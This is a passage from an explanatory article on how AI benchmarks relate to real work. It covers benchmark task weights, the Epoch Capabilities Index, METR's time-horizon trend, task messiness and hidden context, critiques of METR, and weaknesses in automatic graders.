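| Benchmark examples, Wang and colleagues | 45% | 48% |
| Use of Claude, Anthropic | 30% | 42% |
| US employment, Wang and colleagues | 7.6% | 33% |
| US employment, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 3.4% | 31% |

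The two employment figures differ by more than a factor of two, but they change the score by only two points.

Researchers also have to decide how to weight the tasks within an occupation. The studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed use importance, frequency or share of working time, and one counts core tasks double. This choice seems to matter much less than the balance between occupations, which will cause most of the disagreement. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and labour demand, compared equal, importance and frequency weights, and the resulting scores for cognitive occupations correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from its main version.

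All of these weights describe work as it is. A benchmark can also influence what AI developers work on next, and a designer with that in mind may want different weights. *JobBench* (2026), for example, selects the work that experts most want to hand over to AI, instead of the work with the highest economic value. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model the problem as a game in which a designer sets the weights and a laboratory then spends its effort where it will raise the score. With a single test item, the best weight is

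v = xw / (x + rs)

where *w* is the value to society of doing better on the item, *x* is how readily effort improves it, *s* is the random variation in results, and *r* is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If progress is cheap and results are reliable, the weight is close to the item's value. If *rs* is as large as *x*, the weight is half that value, because a laboratory is reluctant to invest in a result that depends heavily on luck.

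Haupt and colleagues took *w* from a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. They applied it to a set of question-answering benchmarks, where plain averaging treats every question as equally valuable. For each mathematics benchmark, other items served the workers' wishes better. They acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and scientists, and a designer who cared most about scientific progress would probably rank mathematics much higher.

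No set of weights is right for every purpose, so a score meant to describe work in general should come with its weights and the reason for choosing them. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents built for work, recommends that benchmark designers state the source of their weights.

### Software as a general tool

The labels may understate how much work software skill covers. An agent that can program can also reconcile accounts, plan deliveries or search thousands of contracts, and Wang and colleagues accept that better software engineering could speed up work in many other fields. An earlier study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), identified five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) that together are used in 287 computer-using occupations and 71.9% of the tasks in those occupations. That percentage includes writing and design, so it overstates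 the share that programming alone covers.

Programming is also only part of what such tasks require. An agent can write a program that finds every termination clause in a company's contracts and still not know which of them a court would refuse to enforce. Researchers have to measure how closely skill in software correlates with skill in law or management, because a map of where the tasks fall doesn't show this. The map also doesn't show that agents are bad at management, since the benchmarks have hardly tested them on it. Some of the gaps are smaller than they look, because Wang and colleagues left out single-step tests, which already cover many of the simpler tasks in neglected fields.

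Some suites have no reason to resemble the labour market. CyberGym would be a worse test of security skills if 11% of its tasks were office administration. METR tends to prioritise evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and a concentration on software and machine learning suits that purpose, because an AI system could be dangerous without being able to do other kinds of work, such as running a restaurant. But this narrow coverage is justified only when people use the scores for the suite's intended purpose. A forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when AI will do most office work also needs evidence about office work.

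## Does skill on these tasks go with skill elsewhere?

If models that were better at software were reliably better at everything else, a forecaster would not need separate evidence about office work. Benchmark scores give this idea some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ranked models on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, then compared the rankings for each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same subject and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another subject almost as well as it predicts its rank on another benchmark in the same subject.

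People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared factor general intelligence, or *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same kind of analysis to 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, and found strong positive correlations among the benchmark scores. Krakauer points out that general intelligence in this sense refers to how abilities correlate, not just how many there are. A set of benchmarks can therefore yield a strong general factor and still leave out most kinds of work.

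### How a capability index works

If scores rise and fall together, a single number for each model can summarise many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index is such a number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the ability of the model, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, α the benchmark's slope, and σ the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons. Here, whole benchmarks take the place of single tasks, and human working time plays no part.

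On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it predicts 40% and 66%. Epoch AI explains that a steep benchmark saturates quickly because a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, while a shallow one can separate a wider range of models.

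Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks, but the method just needs enough overlap to link them. If some models have scores on tests A and B, and others on B and C, test B puts all of them on one scale. The fitting procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one.

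The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 scores 150 on the published scale, which differs from the one in the paper. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162. METR has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues use in their November 2026 update.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their index of ability predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from ability, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² of 0.85). When they used individual benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time.

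That is odd, since SWE-bench Verified and METR's suite both test software engineering. One possible explanation is that the models with SWE-bench Verified scores are mostly recent and have fairly similar horizons. The full index covers models released years apart, and it is easy to predict that GPT-5 will complete longer tasks than GPT-4.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Any two skills that improve over time will correlate across models of different ages, even if the skills are unrelated. The invented scores below, for eight models released over four years, show how strong this effect can be.

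| Year | Model | Coding | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 25 | 35 |
| 2023 | B | 15 | 25 |
| 2024 | C | 45 | 35 |
| 2024 | D | 35 | 45 |
| 2025 | E | 65 | 55 |
| 2025 | F | 55 | 45 |
| 2026 | G | 85 | 55 |
| 2026 | H | 75 | 65 |

Across all eight models, coding and contract law scores have a correlation of 0.89, and a single factor would account for about 95% of the variation in the two (standardised) scores. This is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks, because the correlation is exactly zero once each year's average is subtracted from the scores. The model that codes better is also better at contract law in 2023 and 2025 but worse at it in 2024 and 2026, so among models of the same year, knowing which one codes better doesn't help in guessing which one is better at law.

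Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank them differently. The 0.73 figure therefore reflects both the general improvement of models over time and any tendency for models of the same age to be good or bad at many things at once.

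Comparing models of the same age gives some idea of what remains. Ho and colleagues convert ability, *C*, into a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). This gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, which was released more than two years later. Both figures are within the range of METR's results on its older and newer suites. For OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, released within weeks of each other in 2025, the formula gives 108 and 43 minutes. METR measured about 90 and 80 minutes, according to tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released around the same time, had a measured horizon of only 39 minutes, which tdko found surprisingly low "given how good the model is otherwise".

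Three models are too few to establish a correlation. Still, differences of this size would be too small to see on a chart running from seconds to hours, though they matter a great deal to a company choosing between this year's models.

### The second factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Because the models were released at different times, that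 half includes the effect of general progress.

The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at operating a computer, simulated office work and building factories in the game Factorio, but poor at understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. The remaining components are consistent with noise.

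Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in their index's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google concentrate on different skills.

The number of factors an analysis finds also depends on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to sets of tests that don't cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to achieve that coverage in tests for people. The Epoch index has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues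 acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If the tests leave out nursing and negotiation, we can't tell from the scores whether those skills belong to the general factor.

### One ability or many?

A strong general factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the deep case, models have one underlying ability that governs how well they do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

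The two explanations predict different things about work that developers have neglected. If the deep one is right, better coding models will also be better at managing projects, even if no one trains them for it. If the contingent one is right, models will get better at managing projects when developers invest in it, and how quickly will depend on how much developers spend and whether they can get suitable training data.

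AI history includes examples of both narrow and general skill. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word on web pages, outperformed systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence, though training on such data might still carry over widely. The failure of the repair models at CyberGym also suggests that investing in one kind of task can produce skill that does not extend to others.

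Epoch AI's proposed test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual that models haven't trained on, and see whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The test would also have to compare models of similar age to separate the two explanations.

### Predicting scores on a new coding benchmark

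Ge and colleagues ran a milder test within coding in April 2026. They used results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents try to make programs run faster. They estimated the abilities of models and scaffolds from three of the benchmarks, then tried to predict which tasks agents would solve on the fourth. They did this twice, once holding out SWE-bench Pro and once holding out GSO.

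Ge and colleagues' method had no agent results from the unseen benchmark, so it estimated each task's difficulty from the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code. They turned this material into numbers in two ways, by taking a language model's internal representation of the text and by asking a model to grade features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The predictions distinguished successes from failures significantly better than a baseline that gave every task the evaluated model's average success rate.

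This is useful to people who design benchmarks, because a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. It also supports the claim that success on one coding suite carries over to another. But all four benchmarks consist of programming or command-line tasks with automatic graders, and two of them share a format. Ge and colleagues also had to exclude agents whose model or scaffold did not appear in the other benchmarks. Predicting how well an agent would handle a tenant's complaint or plan a hospital's rota is a much larger extrapolation, and their method would have less information to use, since such jobs rarely come with tests and a reference solution.

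### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and compared them with those from METR's own suite. The other sources included science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American school contest), programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench), operating a desktop computer (OSWorld), using websites (WebArena) and Tesla's self-driving software.

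For most of these benchmarks, METR didn't have people's times and agents' results for each task. Where it had only an overall score, it estimated how long the tasks take people, assumed a slope of 0.6, typical of its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. It warns of larger errors when a model's horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks.

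In science questions, mathematics and software, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, at about 100 minutes and doubling about every four months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR described computer use as about two years behind, since a fiftyfold gap takes nearly two years to close at four months per doubling. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

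These horizon lengths are now out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human success rate on a revised version of OSWorld. The low horizon for computer use in 2025 was a good reason not to apply the software horizon to it at the time, but it didn't mean models would stay bad at using computers. The doubling time seems to carry over between these fields much better than the horizon length does.

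In some fields, a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but METR rejects that figure because a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. Price is also a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant correlation with what the job paid.

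The similar growth rates also don't show that progress in one field causes progress in another, since developers may have worked on all of them at once. METR suggests that its choice of fields could bias the result too. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks, and people may build them where they expect progress soon. Only the self-driving figures didn't come from a benchmark, and they showed the slowest growth. One case isn't enough to tell whether real work improves more slowly in general, particularly as driving systems are very different from language models. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing from the comparison.

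METR's November 2026 update includes some tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same generation of models set records on coding suites.

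### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long jobs

In 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, yet people still wrote their own. Epoch AI offered three explanations for this in its essay on "ten-minute AGI".

Time horizons vary between fields by many orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar analysis to chess and found that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, though they could not have done a day's work in an office. Many jobs also need a success rate of 95% or more, and horizons at that rate are far shorter than an hour.

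The essay's most detailed explanation is that real tasks are hard to separate from the work and context around them. It uses emails from a real inbox as examples. Replying to a message about a possible job takes a few minutes, but the reply depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Following up on a project requires knowing what two people said in an earlier conversation. Giving an AI system access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the rest of this context might mean routinely recording conversations, which would create privacy problems. Epoch AI also rejects the idea that AI could automate the economy by learning every one-second task, because splitting a job into such small pieces makes each piece depend heavily on the others.

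One possible reply is that people use AI too little. The essay accepts that this could be part of the answer, but cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. This is weak evidence, because people who have never tried a tool may misjudge how helpful it would be.

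Demanding 99% reliability from AI is also unfair if people don't achieve it, and the people METR hired often failed too. Epoch AI responds that some of them lacked the right expertise, and that METR's payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up. Colleagues can also ask questions and correct each other's mistakes, so failure rates on isolated tasks may be a poor guide to how reliable people are at work.

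Later results have weakened the essay's argument about differences between fields more than its other arguments. One of its main examples was OSWorld, because people completed the tasks in a median of 112 seconds and the best systems of the time succeeded at little more than 40% of them. Models have since overcome that weakness. Missing context is a more lasting obstacle, since a model with a longer horizon still has no access to what two colleagues agreed in conversation. METR draws much the same conclusion about its own horizons. Epoch AI accepts that METR found exponential improvement on software benchmarks and considers the growth rate more informative than the current level.

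A comparison from November 2026 suggests that the puzzle remains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the horizons that forecasters had extrapolated for recent models from their Epoch index scores. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may arise partly because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, which would shorten the horizon. The extrapolation may also be wrong, because it extends a relationship fitted on weaker models into a range where METR can't measure horizons reliably.

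## How do suite tasks differ from messy work?

Even in software, where the suites have most of their tasks, an agent that scores well may struggle with an ordinary job, because the same work can be much harder at a company than in a suite's container. Suppose a company's billing system has become slow to produce its monthly report of unpaid invoices.

### One slow report, described twice

In a suite, the agent might be told to cut a report's running time from 40 minutes to under two without changing its output. The agent gets a copy of the code and the database in a container. It finds that the program queries the database separately for each of 50,000 customers, and rewrites the program to fetch all the records at once. The grader times the new version and compares its output with the old report line by line. If the agent breaks something, it can restore the original files and start again.

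An employee is more likely to get a message from the finance department that the report is "slow again". The goal is unclear because nobody has said how fast is fast enough. If finance only needs the total by nine in the morning, running the old report overnight would solve the problem.

The employee also needs knowledge that is in neither the message nor the code. Last year, a colleague removed an index, a lookup table that saves the database from reading every record, because it slowed down the nightly import of payments. An employee who didn't know this might add the index back as an obvious remedy. Kwa and colleagues use the term "context" for information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. Their example is a maintainer, a person responsible for a piece of software, who remembers its earlier bugs and knows whether the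 organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

The billing system keeps changing while the employee works. Customers pay their invoices, other teams release new code, and the report runs faster on quiet days, so a faster run on Tuesday may have nothing to do with the employee's change. The company has one full-size test copy of the database, which is free for only two nights before the end of the month. A careless test could email 50,000 customers a second invoice, a mistake that restoring a backup wouldn't undo. A database administrator must approve the change, and finance wants nothing touched in the week it closes the accounts. Getting their agreement takes persuasion and good timing, which suites hardly test.

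METR's tasks lack most of these complications, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgement it calls for. No task involves other agents, and few punish a single mistake or require the solver to ration a resource. The environment rarely changes unless the solver acts on it. METR included few tasks that punish mistakes, partly because they make it more expensive to time people. Leaving out hidden context makes the tasks fairer, and METR had a person complete each one at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

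### Sixteen kinds of messiness

To find out how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that they expected to be typical of real work and to affect agents' success. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each factor as present or absent. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

| Factor | A task has it if... |
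|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | success depends on rationing something the solver can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the solver can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
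| Changing environment | conditions that matter for success change even if the solver does nothing |
| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether the solver's own actions produced an effect |
| Human scoring | the scoring is not entirely automatic |
| Unstated purpose | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | the solver has to guess what the scorer values most |
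| Opponents | another agent or program exploits the solver's weaknesses |
| No way to check | the solver can't check the answer without substantial work |
| Real-time coordination | the solver has to coordinate with others, or run several processes, in real time |
| Self-modification | the solver has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the solver has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
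| Information seeking | the solver needs facts that it could not know beforehand |
| Novelty | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The suite version of the billing job would score zero or one. The employee's version could score ten or eleven, since the only messy features it clearly lacks are opponents, real-time coordination, self-modification, self-improvement and novelty. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

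Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so agents would do worse on them even if messiness made no difference. To separate the two effects, Kwa and colleagues predicted the success rate on each task from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length predicted.

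An agent that succeeds on half of tasks that take a person two hours and have a messiness score of two would succeed on only about 18% of tasks of the same length with a score of six. The agent in the earlier worked example, which had a two-hour horizon, would also succeed 18% of the time on tasks about 12 hours long. Four extra kinds of messiness would therefore lower this agent's success rate as much as a sixfold increase in task length.

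However, messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. The score is also crude because it weights every factor equally, so having to look something up counts as much as having to improve oneself permanently. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because models of the time seemed to perform poorly on them. This probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes the score a poorer guide to much older or newer models.

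Transcripts of the agents' runs give some idea of which kinds of messiness hurt their performance. The models of early 2025 struggled when they had no easy way to check their work. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function and had reason to limit its probes of it. Agents also failed to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after getting an error.

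People and agents don't always find the same things difficult, though. One HCAST task is to find a fact in a collection of documents. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version, with meaningless file names and a question that no longer named the report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was actually the "ARA report", and then guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more broadly. This is only one task, but o1 did better on the version that METR's method would count as more than twice as hard.

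### Does messiness slow the trend?

Forecasters need to know whether messiness slows agents' improvement as well as lowering their success. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a cleaner and a messier group. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

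This result supports the trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves. Agents did worse on messier tasks, so horizons measured on clean tasks overstate the length of the messy jobs they can do. But if agents improve equally fast on both, they will reach the same level on messy work after a delay. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, with one doubling every 218 days, o1's 39-minute horizon would grow to a working month, or 167 hours, in about 4.8 years. Halving every horizon would delay that date by only 218 days, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be another 4.8 years.

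The experiment can't rule out a slower trend on very messy work, because even METR's messier group is fairly clean. If the 8.1-point effect stayed linear, agents would do 47 points worse on a research paper with a messiness score of nine than on an average METR task of the same length. At a score of 15, they would do 96 points worse, which would put nearly every agent's success rate below zero. The effect must therefore stop being linear at some score, but METR had no tasks above eight with which to find that point. Agents could improve equally fast on tasks with scores of two and six and still make little progress on tasks with a score of 12.

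Time Horizon 1.1 did little to fill this gap, because the long tasks that METR (2026) added were HCAST tasks that the original study had left out. The suite gained longer tasks but no new kind of task. METR's November 2026 update did add more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reported that models did poorly on them. Some evidence from the field also suggests that the trend differs. Naam reports that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

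### When the comparison is an employee who knows the code

None of the 16 factors directly measures hidden context. The closest is information seeking, but METR's example of it is probing how an unfamiliar system behaves, which may never reveal why a colleague removed an index. Kwa and colleagues studied context in a separate experiment, using five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and splitting one of the issues in two.

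METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Code they could merge unchanged scored 1, code with only trivial flaws scored 0.75, code that needed minor changes before merging scored 0.25, and code that needed a fundamental rewrite scored 0. METR also had outside contractors attempt four of the issues.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
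|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This is much larger than the factor of 2.3 by which horizons move in ErnestScribbler's test of ordinary differences between people. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. The models did, but seemed to struggle with the wider context of the code. Adding comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models didn't fully succeed in any of about 30 runs.

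The models succeeded about as often as their suite results predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Even when an agent succeeds, a maintainer still has to assess its work. Assessment took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, which would use up much of the time saved on a five-minute repair.

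Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a company wants to compare it with an employee who knows the code. If outsiders take five times as long as the employee, a job at the agent's horizon takes the employee 24 minutes; if they take 18 times as long, it takes just under seven. A job that takes the employee two hours would take an outsider 10 to 36 hours, and the curve from the worked example predicts that the agent would succeed on 20% of the 10-hour jobs and 8% of the 36-hour ones.

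In all four cases, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer needed five minutes or 20. The difference, about 80 minutes on average, looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the project than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. A constant ratio may therefore be the wrong way to extend METR's figures to longer jobs, and the two assumptions give very different results for long horizons.

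| Agent's horizon in outsiders' time | Employee's time if outsiders take 5 times as long | If they take 18 times as long | If they need 80 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 min | 7 min | 40 min |
| 12 hours | 2 h 24 min | 40 min | 10 h 40 min |

METR's timings on SWE-bench Verified fit the idea that learning unfamiliar code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. The benchmark's time labels assume some familiarity with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on two tasks labeled as taking one to four hours.

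Ten tasks are far too few to answer the question. A large project may take weeks to learn, and Kwa and colleagues note that new software engineers often take that long to become productive. These conversions apply to work like the billing report, where an outsider spends much of the time learning what the employee already knows. They should not apply to METR's suite itself, because its tasks need little context and an insider would have less of an advantage.

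Hidden context may also become less of an obstacle as horizons get longer. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to finish their training around then. An AI system that could do a month's work might learn a project as a new employee does, if it had access to the information, and then handle jobs that depend on that knowledge.

### Removing information on purpose

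Comparing contractors with maintainers doesn't separate the effect of knowing the project from differences in skill. A more controlled method is to take tasks that agents can already do and remove information from them. *LHAW* (2026) does this with tasks that include office work in a simulated software company, hiding what the agent should produce, the specific values it should use, or the background it needs to interpret the request.

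For one group of tasks, LHAW required GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to each solve the original at least once in three attempts, so failure on the edited version was more likely to come from missing information than from lack of skill. LHAW then selected 100 edited versions of these tasks and sorted them by what happened when agents tried them. The missing information was critical to the outcome in 31, led to divergent results in 34, and was harmless in 35. Agents can evidently do without some details, presumably by finding them elsewhere or guessing correctly.

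*AM-Bench* (2026) starts from 48 tasks, 28 of them from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and makes six underspecified versions of each, with each version mainly affecting one kind of information. Some of the agent's tools lead to the wrong goal or source, and others reach protected data or go beyond the task's limits, so a bad guess can make the agent break a rule as well as fail. These designs can measure the effect of missing information while keeping results checkable, but the designer always knows what is missing, whereas in a company it may take several conversations to find out whether anyone knows the answer.

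### The critics' case

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived to reveal whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He points out that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the main result because those tasks are the most realistic. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so part of the low score reflects length. The chart covers only models from 2025 and earlier. Even the messier half is much cleaner than many real jobs, so agents of that period would probably have done worse on those jobs.

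Witkin also questions whether agents had seen the tasks before. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in METR's study, 11 have public solutions, and another 10 have public tasks but no public solutions. Agents can't have memorised a solution to the billing problem, because nobody has published one.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also paid people by the hour, which Witkin argues rewarded slowness despite bonuses for speed. The pay scheme may also have encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, and the published times don't show how large either effect was.

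Witkin disputes that such errors leave the trend intact. Specialists might be only slightly faster on short tasks but much faster on long ones, and then horizons measured in specialists' time would grow more slowly than METR's chart suggests. METR's few direct comparisons suggest the opposite, since the gap between outsiders and insiders was proportionally largest on the shortest jobs. If that pattern held in general, horizons would grow faster when measured in insiders' time than in outsiders' time.

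*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects to METR's choice of tasks that need little context, when METR could have timed people who already had the context. Low-context tasks put the person and the agent on an equal footing, but they remove an advantage that people have in most software jobs, which is that they already know the project. A company deciding whether to automate a job needs to compare the agent with someone who has that knowledge. The critique recommends using tasks that need as much context as an average software job, and timing people who are familiar with that context.

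Naam traces the problem to automatic grading, which favours clear-cut tasks. A program can time the billing report, but it can't easily judge whether finance needed a faster report. Even a result that passes every test may not be usable.

### What METR concedes

Kwa accepts much of this criticism in the January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons. Kwa writes that METR's tasks need less context than real work and are better defined and less messy. Kwa adds that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Laboratories can also use any automatically gradable task for training. METR would therefore have to make its tasks more realistic than the laboratories' training tasks to avoid overstating real performance, and Kwa considers this hard.

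The lack of other people in suite tasks matters more as time horizons grow. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but most human projects that last for months require collaboration. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

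Kwa still defends the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six or seven months, and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. Kwa considers these more important than any model's exact horizon. The messiness experiment supports that position for software tasks with messiness scores up to eight, but the billing report would probably score above eight.

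## Is work that passes an automatic grader good enough to use?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from automatic graders. A grader can pass bad work (a false positive), which makes an agent look more capable than it is, or fail good work (a false negative), which makes the agent look less capable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid coding task as one where every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. The suites that researchers have audited fall well short of that standard.

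### How graders go wrong

Many of the false positives come from tests that check too little. One task in SWE-bench Pro requires a cache, which saves results so that a program can reuse them, but the task's tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stores anything would pass.

False negatives often arise because open-source developers write tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible way of making it. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another task, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only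 one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

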